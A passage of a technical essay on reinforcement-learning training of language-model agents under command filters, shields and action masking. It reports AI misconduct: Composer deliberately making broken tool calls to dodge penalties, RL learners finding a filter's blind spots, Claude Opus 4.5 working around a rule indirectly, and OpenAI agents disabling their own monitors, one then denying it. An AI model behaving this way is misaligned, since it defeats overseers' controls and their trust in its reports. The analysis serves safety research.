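Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that a scaled penalty worked better than a constant one, but shell commands have no obvious scale. The difference between thrusts of 11 and 20 can be calculated, whereas nobody can measure how far `rm -r data` is from the nearest safe command. Krasowski and colleagues note that such a distance may not exist when the actions are separate options. A developer could instead set each rule's penalty by severity, perhaps 0.05 for opening an editor and 0.8 for contacting a forbidden server, though these numbers would rest on the developer's judgement.

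### Safe substitutes for language-model agents

Replacing an action makes most sense when refusing it is dangerous. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that steers a car towards an obstacle. A guard that only rejects the agent's next instruction leaves the car on course for a crash.

ReGuard is a guard trained from a language model with only one billion parameters. It learned, through reinforcement learning in a simulator, to predict whether an action would later lead to a crash and to choose a safer one. At each step, the driving agent read a text description of the road and chose one of three steering commands. When ReGuard chose every command itself, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 31.7% when GPT-4o was instructed to do the same job.

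The researchers used ReGuard as a shield for three Llama models of different sizes and compared it with a guard that stopped the run when it detected danger. Stopping runs led to the fewest crashes, but no more runs reached the goal than with no guard, because it only cut short the runs that were going wrong. With ReGuard's substitute actions, more runs reached the goal for all three models.

Adding substitute actions to the stopping guard hardly helped. The guard looked only one step ahead, so a crash was often unavoidable by the time it detected the danger. A substitute works only if the guard acts while a safe action is still available, as the formal shield for the water tank does by keeping the valve closed above 93 litres.

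In a second test, an agent had to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget before checkout and had time to remove at most five items. ReGuard succeeded on seven of eight starting carts, the model it was built from on five, and GPT-4o, with no special training, on seven. Eight carts are too few to tell with any confidence which model is better.

These results come from language models, but Pandya and colleagues trained only the guard, not the agents it guarded. There were also few choices, as there are when MENTOR proposes an economy seat. A program can search for substitutes when tool calls have labelled fields. For example, *LEANGUARD* can look for a similar call that preserves the user's intent and prove that the policy permits the call before running it. For an arbitrary shell command, a program would often have to guess what the agent was trying to achieve.

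If a developer uses substitutes in training, the transcript has to separate the agent's text from the filter's. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) explains that GRPO weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. This ratio makes sense only for text that the policy generated. The trainer should therefore store the proposed command as the agent's action, and treat the substitute, its output and a notice of the change as tool output, which the update ignores.

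The problem in the table remains, because the forbidden command received +0.77 in both rollouts for what the substitute did. Alshiekh and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because their shield stays on and maps every unsafe action to a safe one. If the agent may later run without the filter, the trainer can exclude the forbidden command from the update or give it its own negative credit.

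### Ending the rollout

Ending the rollout when a command is blocked is the simplest response, and sometimes the only responsible one, such as when the agent may already have damaged something that later steps depend on. It also prevents the agent from later completing the task and earning a reward that makes up for the forbidden command.

Ending a rollout at a blocked action means the agent gets no practice continuing after a refusal. Early in training, when blocks are common, this may leave little to learn from. Suppose an agent solves 10% of its tasks and triggers the filter in 60% of its rollouts, regardless of whether they would have succeeded. If the agent may continue after a block, 57% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one success. If every block ends the rollout, only 28% do. In the other groups all rewards are zero, so they give GRPO no learning signal.

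Ending a rollout can also be too lenient. In the example, the ended rollouts received −0.77, the same as the clean failures, so a forbidden command brings no extra penalty on a task that the agent is likely to fail. It can even reduce the total penalty if the trainer also penalizes effort. Cursor subtracts a penalty that rises with the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, to make its model quick on easy tasks. Under such a rule, an agent that triggers the filter at its third command loses less than one that works for an hour and fails, so training can favor using a forbidden command to give up early. The trainer can prevent this by scoring a rollout that ends in a block below the worst ordinary failure.

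### What happened when Cursor dropped rollouts

An agent that is heading for failure does better if the trainer drops its rollout, because advantages are relative. A blocked command in a dropped rollout gets neither credit nor blame. In the example, the three clean successes that remain each get +1 and the three clean failures each get −1, while a dropped rollout counts for 0.

Cursor's model Composer learned to exploit this. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe training the model on its work for real users, with new versions as often as every five hours. Composer sometimes produced invalid tool calls, and the developers at first discarded those examples. Composer then learned to emit broken calls deliberately on tasks that it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for them. The developers fixed the problem by keeping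 the broken calls in the data as negative examples. (Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions.)

This evidence comes from training a language-model agent, though the calls were malformed, not dangerous. If the trainer dropped rollouts blocked by a safety filter, the agent would similarly learn to avoid low rewards by proposing forbidden commands whenever a task went badly. That would be worse than making malformed calls, because safety would depend on the filter catching every forbidden command.

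Together AI excludes unfinished rollouts, as described earlier, to stop the agent from earning credit for work it never submitted, which is a different purpose. In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, this filter prevented or delayed reward collapse. During training with the filter, the agent also wrote less at each step and took more steps.

Ignoring overlong rollouts could, in principle, also let an agent avoid a penalty on tasks it can't solve by continuing until it reaches the limit. Together AI doesn't report this behavior. Reaching the limit takes many more steps than making one broken call, so an agent is less likely to discover and repeat it. The wider evidence on ignoring overlong rollouts is mixed. Cursor saw no benefit in small trials and kept them when training Composer 2. Its report cites one group that found gains on short and medium-length reasoning tasks, and another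 that found the practice made outputs grow too quickly.

A developer who only wants to stop lucky successes from earning credit can score unfinished rollouts as failures instead of ignoring them. This stops the agent from avoiding a failing score by not finishing, although it also penalizes an agent that was slow but on the right track. For the same reason, dropping a rollout is safe only when the agent can't cause the event that gets it dropped.

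### Matching the response to the block

A single filter may block a text editor, a risky clean-up command and a connection to an unknown server, and these blocks should not all get the same response. The suggestions below are based on the arithmetic and on separate experiments, not on a direct comparison of all five responses in one coding agent.

| Kind of block | Response | Effect on the reward | Reason |
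|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive program or malformed call | Return an error with a hint and continue | None, or a very small penalty | The lost time is already a cost, and the agent needs practice at recovering |
| Refusal by a learned guard with frequent false alarms | Return the guard's reason and continue | None | A penalty would mostly fall on legitimate commands |
| Risky command with a legitimate aim, such as `pkill python` to stop a hung server | Return an error that names a safer command, and continue | Negative credit for the refused call only | The repair still deserves its reward |
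| Call with one clear safe equivalent, such as an economy seat in place of business class | Run the substitute and tell the agent | No positive credit for the proposed call | The substitute's success would otherwise reinforce the forbidden proposal |
| Attempt to reach a forbidden server or use someone else's password | End the rollout and keep the log | A score below that of an ordinary failure | A score of 0 costs nothing on a task that the agent would fail anyway |
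| Fault outside the agent's control, such as a crash of the filter's own server | Drop the rollout and run the task again | None | The agent can't use the fault to escape a bad score |

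## Whether the agent learns to ignore the block or to work around it

Suppose a filter blocks a coding agent in training from running `pkill python`. Thousands of rollouts later, the agent may still propose the command as often as before, it may have switched to a safer command that does the same job, or it may have found a form of the command that the filter misses. Research on simpler learners shows that the outcome depends partly on the training algorithm, especially on which action gets the credit when the filter steps in.

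### Interruptions that should leave no trace

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* begins with a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These shutdowns reduce the reward the robot gets from working outside, which unintentionally gives it an incentive to stay indoors.

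Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy instead of an event in its environment. With π as the policy and *h* as the history so far, the interrupted policy is

$$\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta\, I(h)\, \pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid h) + \bigl(1-\theta\, I(h)\bigr)\, \pi(a \mid h)$$

Here *I*(*h*) measures how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, π^INT is the imposed behaviour (such as "stop moving"), and θ caps the probability that the interruption takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts as though nobody will interrupt it again. Such an agent has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

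Q-learning and Sarsa differ in whether interruptions affect what they learn. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by assuming that the learner will choose the best available action at every later step, so an interruption at the next step doesn't affect the estimate. Sarsa uses the action that was actually taken next, even if it was forced, so interruptions lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, one action earns 1 per step but leads to a state where an interruption can force the learner to earn 0. The other earns 0.9 and never leads to an interruption. Once interruptions are at least 50% likely, a learner that takes them into account chooses the action that earns 0.9. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update samples the next action from its own policy instead of using the forced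 one.

The proofs require every action to still run occasionally, so θ may approach 1 but can't equal 1 from the start. A filter that stops every forbidden command violates this condition. The learner never sees the reward a forbidden command would have earned, and the theorem no longer determines what the learner will come to prefer.

### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this work from interruptions to any mechanism that changes actions. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of states, actions and rewards, and add one component. A modified-action Markov decision process is a tuple

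$$(\mathcal S, \mathcal A, P_S, P_A, R, \gamma)$$

with states, actions, transition probabilities *P*_S, a reward function *R*, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. The new component, *P*_A(*a* | π, *s*), is the probability that action *a* runs in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. Without a shield, it equals π(*a* | *s*). A command filter sets it to zero for every forbidden command and moves that probability to "return an error".

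*P*_A depends on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects a neural network's internal activity or simulates the agent elsewhere before letting it proceed.

In an ordinary decision process, the goals that common algorithms pursue all lead to an optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt prove that this is no longer true when something can modify the agent's actions.

**Direct reward maximisation** optimises only the total reward that a policy earns. Evolution strategies, for example, try slightly different policies and keep those that score well. The best policy under this objective is the one that earns the most reward with the shield in place. The learner therefore takes the shield into account and avoids it whenever doing so earns more reward.

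**Bellman optimality** is the objective behind Q-learning. The value *Q* of an action satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb E_{s'}\Bigl[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr]$$

where *s*′ is the next state. *P*_A doesn't appear anywhere in this equation, so its solution is the best policy for a world without the shield.

**Policy-value methods** such as Sarsa replace Q-learning's maximum with the value of one next action. If the update samples that action from the agent's policy ("virtual" Sarsa), the learner ignores the shield, as Q-learning does. If the update uses the action that ran ("empirical" Sarsa), the learner accounts for the shield in later steps but not when choosing the present action, and the equations sometimes have no solution.

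### Two incentives to avoid the shield

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent can escape having its actions modified. An adversarial state incentive is an incentive to reach states where the shield constrains the agent less, for example by disabling an off switch or moving out of a supervisor's view. An adversarial policy incentive is an incentive to shape the policy so that the shield doesn't trigger now.

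| Objective | Steer towards less constrained states | Avoid triggering the shield now |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reward maximisation | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality (Q-learning) | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Yes | No |

"Adversarial" also covers some harmless conduct. If the filter refuses `pkill python` and an agent stops its own hung server by process ID instead, it is avoiding the trigger just as much as an agent that disguises the forbidden command.

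### What the learners did

The researchers built a small environment to separate the objectives. The agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task honestly earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one more point in either setting. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

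Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The expected rewards below follow from the rules of the environment.

| Learner | Choice | In the simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, but aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
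| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

The evolution strategy behaved well where the supervisor was watching and exploited the flaw where doing so mattered, but it needed far more training to learn this. The other three started with the honest policy because of how the program broke ties, then switched to policies that earned less.

Langlois and Everitt also used two grid worlds adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In one, the agent's path to a goal crosses a square that has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode. A button on a longer path disables this interruption. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the button alone, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy pressed it. In the other world, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves become random. Q-learning and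 virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it, so an algorithm that disregards changes to its actions also fails to take damage to itself into account.

In their original experiments, Leike and colleagues found that A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button. Policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, directly raise the probability of actions that preceded high rewards. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, stopped learning to press it only after a small code change made it learn from the action that ran instead of the one it had proposed.

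### A learner that found the filter's blind spot

Langlois and Everitt deliberately built a weakness into their supervisor, which judged the agent only by its behaviour in the simulation. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) studied a learned filter, whose weaknesses were unplanned. A person watched a program learn Atari games for four and a half hours and blocked every action that would cause a "catastrophe", such as losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. The researchers then trained an image classifier to imitate the person's decisions. For the rest of training, the classifier replaced forbidden actions with safe ones, and the learner received a penalty for each block.

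In *Road Runner*, the player flees from a coyote. Learners often discover that dying at the right moment lets them replay the first level, where they score more than on the second. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the learner found another way, which was to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The classifier presumably failed because this position looked unlike its training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of a learner with no filter.

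Saunders and colleagues describe the learner as searching at random for inputs that the classifier mislabels. They spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier, which cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Without a filter, the rate was 0.005.

In *Pong*, by contrast, the filter never failed. Its task was to keep the paddle out of a zone at the bottom of the screen, and it worked even on a learner that had been rewarded in earlier training for entering that zone. The zone was easy to recognise, and the normal game offered no reward for going there. In *Road Runner*, the catastrophes were varied, and the learner earned points by getting past the filter. A command filter is closer to the harder *Road Runner* case when a forbidden command would help the agent pass its tests.

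### Which case fits a language-model agent

Langlois and Everitt didn't test language models, so the answer for GRPO is an inference from their theory.

The trainer normally stores the command that the agent wrote, even if the filter stopped it. Langlois and Everitt point out that this matters because, if the learner records its action before a filter changes or blocks it, the filter's effect becomes part of how the environment responds, and even Q-learning takes it into account. This works when the filter responds only to the proposed action and the state, as a command filter does.

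The probability of a whole rollout τ is then

$$p_w(\tau) = \prod_t \pi_w(u_t \mid h_t)\; E(o_t \mid h_t, u_t)$$

where *u*_t is the proposed call, *h*_t is everything that came before it, *o*_t is the output, and *w* stands for the model's weights. *E* describes the sandbox and the filter together, so a refusal is one possible output. The weights affect only π, which gives the standard policy gradient for the expected reward:

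$$\nabla_w\, \mathbb E[r] = \mathbb E\Bigl[\, r(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_w \log \pi_w(u_t \mid h_t) \Bigr]$$

This gradient points towards higher reward with the filter in place. GRPO approximates it by comparing rollouts and, unlike the maximum in Q-learning, does not assume a future without the filter. GRPO is therefore closest to direct reward maximisation, the objective that allows both incentives.

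The agent has an incentive to work around a block only if doing so raises its reward. Suppose a filter refuses a command in all eight rollouts of a task, and the reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. Two rollouts reword the command so that the filter misses it, and both pass. The other six accept the refusal, and two of them pass. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the two rollouts that reworded the command each get an advantage of +1, while the six that accepted the refusal average −0.33. If the refusal had named a safer command that worked just as well, all eight would have passed and every advantage would be zero.

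A penalty for blocked actions can create an incentive to evade the filter. Suppose all eight rollouts pass, but four propose the plain command first and lose half a point, while the other four write a version that the filter misses. The evasive rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Without the penalty, all eight would have had the same advantage.

The agent also has to happen to find a workaround before training can reinforce it. If one rollout in 10,000 finds one, then 512 rollouts per step, as in NVIDIA's smaller experiments, would produce about one every 20 steps. If that rollout is the only success in its group of 32, its advantage is √31, or about 5.6, so a single discovery can have a large effect. A language model may find workarounds faster than the *Road Runner* learner, because its training data describes many ways to do the same thing in a shell.

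Several things weaken this inference. The theory describes what learners do in the limit of unlimited training, in environments small enough to represent in a table. GRPO limits each update, may penalise drift from the original model, and can settle on a mediocre policy. Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, on a choice among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, where the environment favoured actions to which the policy gave low probability. The evolution strategy learned to earn 0.55 on average. REINFORCE earned −0.54, less than any other algorithm, and they left a precise explanation of its behaviour to future work. A command filter doesn't depend on the policy's probabilities like this, but the result is a reason not to assume that every policy-gradient method finds the best response to a shield.

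### The price of ignoring the block

A developer could try to make a language-model agent ignore the filter. Leike and colleagues mention a proposal to continue an interrupted episode in simulation. For a coding agent, the trainer could run the blocked command in a disposable copy of the sandbox, finish the rollout there, and base the reward on the result. The filter would then have no effect on the score, so the agent would gain nothing by evading it. This approach isn't possible for commands that reach outside services.

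The objection to an agent that ignores the block is that it keeps proposing the dangerous action. It has learned that the action works, so safety depends on the filter catching every attempt for as long as anyone uses the agent. If someone removes the filter, the commands will run. Leaving the blocked command out of the training update wouldn't help much, because the agent would get no credit for the plain command but full credit for a disguised one that succeeds. Orseau and Armstrong similarly warn that removing interrupted histories from the training data is likely to introduce a bias, and they leave open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

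Open attempts at blocked actions have the advantage of making problems easier to notice. Langlois and Everitt write that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably the preferable learners in their supervisor experiment, even though they earn the least reward, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious. The evolution strategy's behaviour does not reveal the flaw. Similarly, a developer who sees many blocked `pkill` commands in a log can tell that the agent needs a better way to stop a hung server.

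The best outcome for a coding agent, though, is a third one, in which it learns to take a permitted route. Penalties can bring this about, but perhaps not permanently. In *Pong*, the shielded learner eventually attempted the forbidden move only about once in 80 episodes, but it never stopped completely while it was still learning. When Saunders and colleagues froze the network, attempts fell to about one in 300 episodes, and to none if the learner also always took its most probable action. They concluded that the learner kept forgetting that the move was bad once it had stopped making it.

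The developer can't tell a permitted route from an evasion by the reward or the count of blocked actions, because the tests pass and the count falls in either case. The developer needs a record that doesn't depend on the filter's judgement, such as the operating system's log of which processes ended and what ended them. If the log shows a forbidden effect that the filter didn't block, the agent has found a gap in the rule. The trainer should then score the rollout as a failure, and the developer should fix the rule before the next update reinforces the use of the gap. Rollouts that succeed soon after a refusal are a good place to look first.

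### How recent agents have reacted to restrictions

Recent language-model agents sometimes work around restrictions, but few published cases show that they learned to do so by training against a filter. Coding agents that find a file locked against editing often get the tests to pass another way instead of reporting the lock. The theory predicts a workaround here, because an agent that accepts the restriction fails the task. However, the agents may have learned this habit in earlier training that rewarded them for passing tests but not for stopping to report a problem.

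The wording of a restriction can affect whether a model works around it. On a customer-service benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found indirect ways to make changes that a written rule was meant to prevent. According to Anthropic, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, the behaviour appeared without explicit instruction and persisted across several checkpoints (saved versions of the model). It disappeared when the wording made clear that the rule was meant to prevent modifications by any route, including indirect ones. Anthropic called the solution creative problem solving, but added that in other contexts such behaviour could count as gaming the rules. A refusal message that explains a rule's purpose might therefore work better than one that names only the forbidden command, at least for a model inclined to follow instructions.

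Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 look more like the result of an incentive to reach a less constrained state. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one agent switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system, and another removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then denied doing so. Both were doing internal coding jobs, and neither is reported to have been reacting to a refusal. The first agent had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, so it may have applied that instruction too broadly. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation and hadn't determined whether the agents were overzealous or inclined to evade monitoring. It had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, but the rate can't be calculated without the number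 of jobs.

Cursor's Composer, which deliberately made broken tool calls, is better evidence about training. It exploited a rule in the trainer rather than getting a dangerous command through a filter, but training changed how it used tools in response to what happened to its calls, as expected under direct reward maximisation.

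## Masking forbidden actions while the model writes a tool call

When a filter blocks a finished call, the agent gets an error message, and training can reinforce whichever reaction to it earns more reward. A developer who controls how the model generates text can instead make the forbidden call impossible to write, which is called action masking and is the pre-shield described in the first section.

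Suppose an agent has three tools. In its current situation, it calls `purge` with probability 0.6, `archive` with probability 0.3 and `read` with probability 0.1, and the rules forbid `purge` until a backup exists. The mask *m* is 1 for a permitted tool and 0 for a forbidden one. The software multiplies each probability by the mask, then divides by the total that remains:

$$\pi^{m}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, m(s,a)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, m(s,b)}$$

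The permitted tools have a total probability of 0.4, so `archive` rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and `read` to 0.25.

The software changes the model's scores before they become probabilities. The model gives each option a score, or logit, and the softmax function makes the option's probability proportional to *e* raised to that score. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, describe the usual method, which replaces the logit of each forbidden action with a large negative number such as −10⁸. They prove that training on the masked probabilities still follows a valid policy gradient, because the mask is one more step in calculating the policy.

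Researchers also use "masking" to mean leaving tool output out of the training update, as in *Tool-Star* (2025), where the reward collapsed without it. Unlike an action mask, this kind of masking doesn't restrict what the model can write.

### From tool names to tokens

A language model writes a tool name one token at a time, so the mask has to act on the next token. Constrained decoding does this with a grammar, a formal description of every permitted output. The grammar can come from a schema that lists the tools and the fields each one needs. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, write the masked probability as

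$$\pi^{G}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\mathbf 1[\,y_t \in M_G(y_{<t})\,]}{\sum_{v \in M_G(y_{<t})} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*_{<t} is the text generated so far, and *M*_G is the set of next tokens that can still lead to a complete permitted output. The software recalculates this set after every token, so every finished call has a valid format.

The set depends only on whether a permitted ending exists, however unlikely the model is to write it. Suppose a model starts a tool name with `delete` 90% of the time and `read` 10% of the time. After `delete`, it writes the forbidden `_database` 99% of the time and the permitted `_draft` 1% of the time. After `read`, it always writes `_file`.

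The mask has to leave `delete` available because `delete_draft` is a permitted call. The masked model therefore still starts with `delete` 90% of the time, and then it can only write `_draft`. This protects the database, but `delete_draft` now makes up 90% of the agent's calls. Without the mask, it would make up 0.9% of all calls and 8% of permitted calls (0.009/(0.009 + 0.1)).

Tuccio and colleagues call such a token a trap. The exact remedy is to keep the probabilities of permitted calls in their original proportions, which requires adding up the probabilities of all possible endings. Software could do this for a short list of tool names, but it is generally impractical for longer outputs.

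### MENTOR's token shield

One version of MENTOR, the shield for agents that follow a company manual, masks tokens. Before each turn, it uses the record of earlier calls to work out which tool names and argument values the manual currently forbids.

The model writes a tool's name before its arguments, so masking the name blocks every call to that tool. In the travel example, the manual forbids a business-class flight but allows the same flight in economy. If the shield masked `book_flight`, the agent couldn't book either. Anand and colleagues therefore mask a name only if every call with that name is unsafe. Every `book_flight` call is unsafe at the start of the task, when the agent hasn't checked the distance and the manual forbids all bookings.

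Tool names can also share their first tokens. For example, the manual forbids flights but allows trains between cities less than 500 km apart. The shield must leave `book` available because `book_train` starts with it, and it masks a later token only if that token could lead to `book_flight` but not to any safe name. In arguments, it masks a token only if that token completes a forbidden value, such as `business`.

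The shield also raises the probability of calls that would advance the task. With *p*(τ) as the model's probability for token τ, the new weights are

$$\tilde p(\tau) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the shield masks } \tau\\ p(\tau) + \eta\, b_\tau & \text{if } \tau \text{ continues a recommended call}\\ p(\tau) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the software rescales them to add up to 1. Anand and colleagues set η to 0.5. The counter *b* starts at 1 and grows each time the agent passes over the recommended call. In the three-tool example, treating each name as one token, a recommendation for `read` gives weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, so its probability is 0.67 instead of 0.25. If the agent still chooses `archive`, the probability of `read` rises to 0.79 on the next turn.

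MENTOR restricts each argument separately, but two acceptable values may be unsafe together, so it also checks the finished call. It does not restrict text outside tool calls, so the model can still write in its reasoning that it plans a forbidden booking.

The token shield helped most where an agent had trouble following written advice. On the MANTRA tasks, it raised the share that Llama 3.1 solved in all five attempts from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. But on AgentOrca, written advice alone worked better for all four models. Llama 3.1 solved 76% of the banking tasks with advice alone and 43% with the token shield, which also gives advice. Traps like `delete_draft` may partly explain this. Anand and colleagues also warn that the shield can cause unexpected output if it doesn't match each model's tokens and tool-call format. They used it only on models that were already trained, so these results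 don't cover its use during training.

### What a mask can enforce

| Rule | Can a mask enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Every call has the right format | Yes, with a grammar for the format |
| The agent never calls the purge tool | Yes, by masking the tool's name |
| The cabin class is economy | Yes, by masking the other listed values |
| A refund never exceeds the price of the order | Only if the software looks up the price and builds a new grammar for that call |
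| No large payment goes to a new recipient | Only if the mask on the second field depends on what the model wrote in the first |
| No shell command deletes user data | No, because the text of a command doesn't determine its effect |

A grammar that bans dangerous command text has the same gaps as a blocklist of text patterns.

It is also hard to choose when to mask. Suppose the model is writing `rm -r data`. The next token might be `/cache`, which would make a disastrous command harmless, so masking `data` would block legitimate work. If the software waits until the command is complete, it can only mask the token that ends the call. The model then has to keep adding to a finished command until the text happens to satisfy the grammar.

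Masking also requires checking every option before the agent chooses, while a command filter checks only the call the agent wrote. Krasowski and colleagues note that identifying all safe actions can take too long in complex, time-critical situations.

### A ratio that is wrong before any learning

Masking during training can go wrong in a way that produces no error message. The problem lies in the probability ratio that GRPO applies to each token. With *A* as the advantage, the trainer maximises

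$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\bigr), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{sampled}}(a \mid s)}$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Before the first update, the two models are identical, so ρ should be 1.

Suppose the rollout software samples `archive` with the mask on, with probability 0.75, and the trainer recalculates that probability without the mask as 0.3. The ratio is 0.3/0.75 = 0.4, even though the model hasn't been updated yet. For `read`, it is 0.1/0.25, also 0.4. The starting ratio always equals the total probability the unmasked model gives to the permitted options.

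| Feedback | ρ*A* | Clipped value | Smaller of the two | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, *A* = +1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | The model learns at 40% of the normal strength |
| Negative, *A* = −1 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 | The model learns nothing |

The −0.8 is a constant, so a small change in the model doesn't alter it and the gradient is zero. According to *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026), this rule is meant to stop the update once the ratio has left the window and the advantage would push it further out. Here the ratio is outside the window because the mask is missing, but the trainer treats it as if the model had already learned to avoid the tool.

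The agent therefore learns from successful `archive` calls but not from failed ones. Negative feedback disappears whenever the total probability of the permitted options is below 0.8, which is when the agent most often attempts forbidden actions. The limit on positive feedback is also too loose, because the ratio doesn't reach 1.2 until the unmasked probability of `archive` has risen from 0.3 to 0.9.

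Other safeguards can discard the successes too. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines methods for handling tokens whose probabilities differ between the rollout software and the trainer. One, IcePop, mainly drops tokens with a ratio below 0.5, so it would remove every call in this example.

The fix is to save the mask with each sampled token and apply it again in the trainer. The ratio is then 0.75/0.75 = 1, and both kinds of feedback work normally. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the same method, used for a different reason. DeepSeek's rollout software never samples very unlikely tokens, which amounts to a mask, and the trainer reuses that mask so that both probabilities are computed over the same tokens. The paper reports that this helped keep the model's language consistent during training, but gives no figures.

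A mask may apply to only part of a tool call. In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026), a model picks a conversation strategy from a fixed list and then writes a free reply. The trainer calculates the strategy's old and new probabilities over the list, and the reply's over the whole vocabulary. A tool call needs the same treatment if its name comes from a fixed list and its argument is free text.

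### Constrained decoding in language-model training

Tuccio and colleagues applied a grammar throughout their training of language models. The tasks were translating English into sign-language glosses (written labels for signs), classifying scientific abstracts and extracting names from text. For each input, they sampled three answers from the model and found a fourth by searching for likely outputs. A frozen copy of the model scored each answer by how likely it was given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from it, so the training didn't need known correct answers.

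The table shows scores out of 100 before and after training for three sizes of Llama model, all with the grammar on.

| Task | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-language glosses | 34.2 → 57.0 | 62.8 → 68.6 | 61.1 → 75.4 |
| Classification | 38.4 → 39.4 | 44.2 → 49.2 | 47.8 → 56.0 |
| Name extraction | 43.5 → 57.8 | 68.1 → 81.2 | 75.2 → 78.7 |

The average gain is 9.8 points. The untrained model can achieve some of this gain by comparing several partial answers as it writes. On name extraction, this search did better than training for all three models, but it requires about three times as much computing each time someone uses the model.

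These results suggest that a model can adapt to a grammar and avoid its traps. They don't measure the effect of masking itself, because every model in the comparison was trained with the grammar. Tuccio and colleagues also note that changing the grammar would require retraining, which is a drawback for a developer who expects to revise the rules.

Their trainer deliberately calculates probabilities without the mask, because masking could raise a very unlikely token's probability to nearly 1 if the alternatives were forbidden. Leaving out the mask doesn't cause the 0.4 problem here, because their training method uses neither a ratio nor clipping. A developer who did the same in GRPO, but recorded masked probabilities during sampling, would have the problem.

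Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VAM*, avoid the mismatch by writing the mask into the prompt. They trained a language model to play chess by giving it a list of permitted moves. A move outside the list ended the attempt and earned a penalty. If the model didn't find the best move, the software removed the moves the model had tried from the list and asked again. The model learned faster and played better than strong baselines, in puzzles and full games.

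Nothing alters the model's probabilities here, so the ratio starts at 1. But the model can still name a forbidden move, and the program has to catch it afterwards. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt would likewise guide an agent but not prevent it from calling other tools.

None of these experiments tested safety. The grammars controlled the form of an answer or the choice of a move, and a forbidden output would have done no harm.

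### What remains when the mask is lifted

Once the ratio is corrected, the forbidden tool's logit no longer receives a gradient, because the mask has replaced it with a constant. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out the odd consequence that training penalizes a permitted action that turns out badly more than a forbidden one.

Return to the three tools, and suppose for now that the model stores separate logits for every state. Training goes well and raises the masked probability of `archive` from 0.75 to 0.9. The odds of `archive` against `read` have gone from 3:1 to 9:1, a factor of 3. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, prove that such updates add up to zero across the available actions, so the two logits moved by equal amounts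 in opposite directions. The weight of `archive` therefore grew by a factor of √3, and the weight of `read` shrank by the same factor. If the developer now removes the mask, the forbidden tool has the probability

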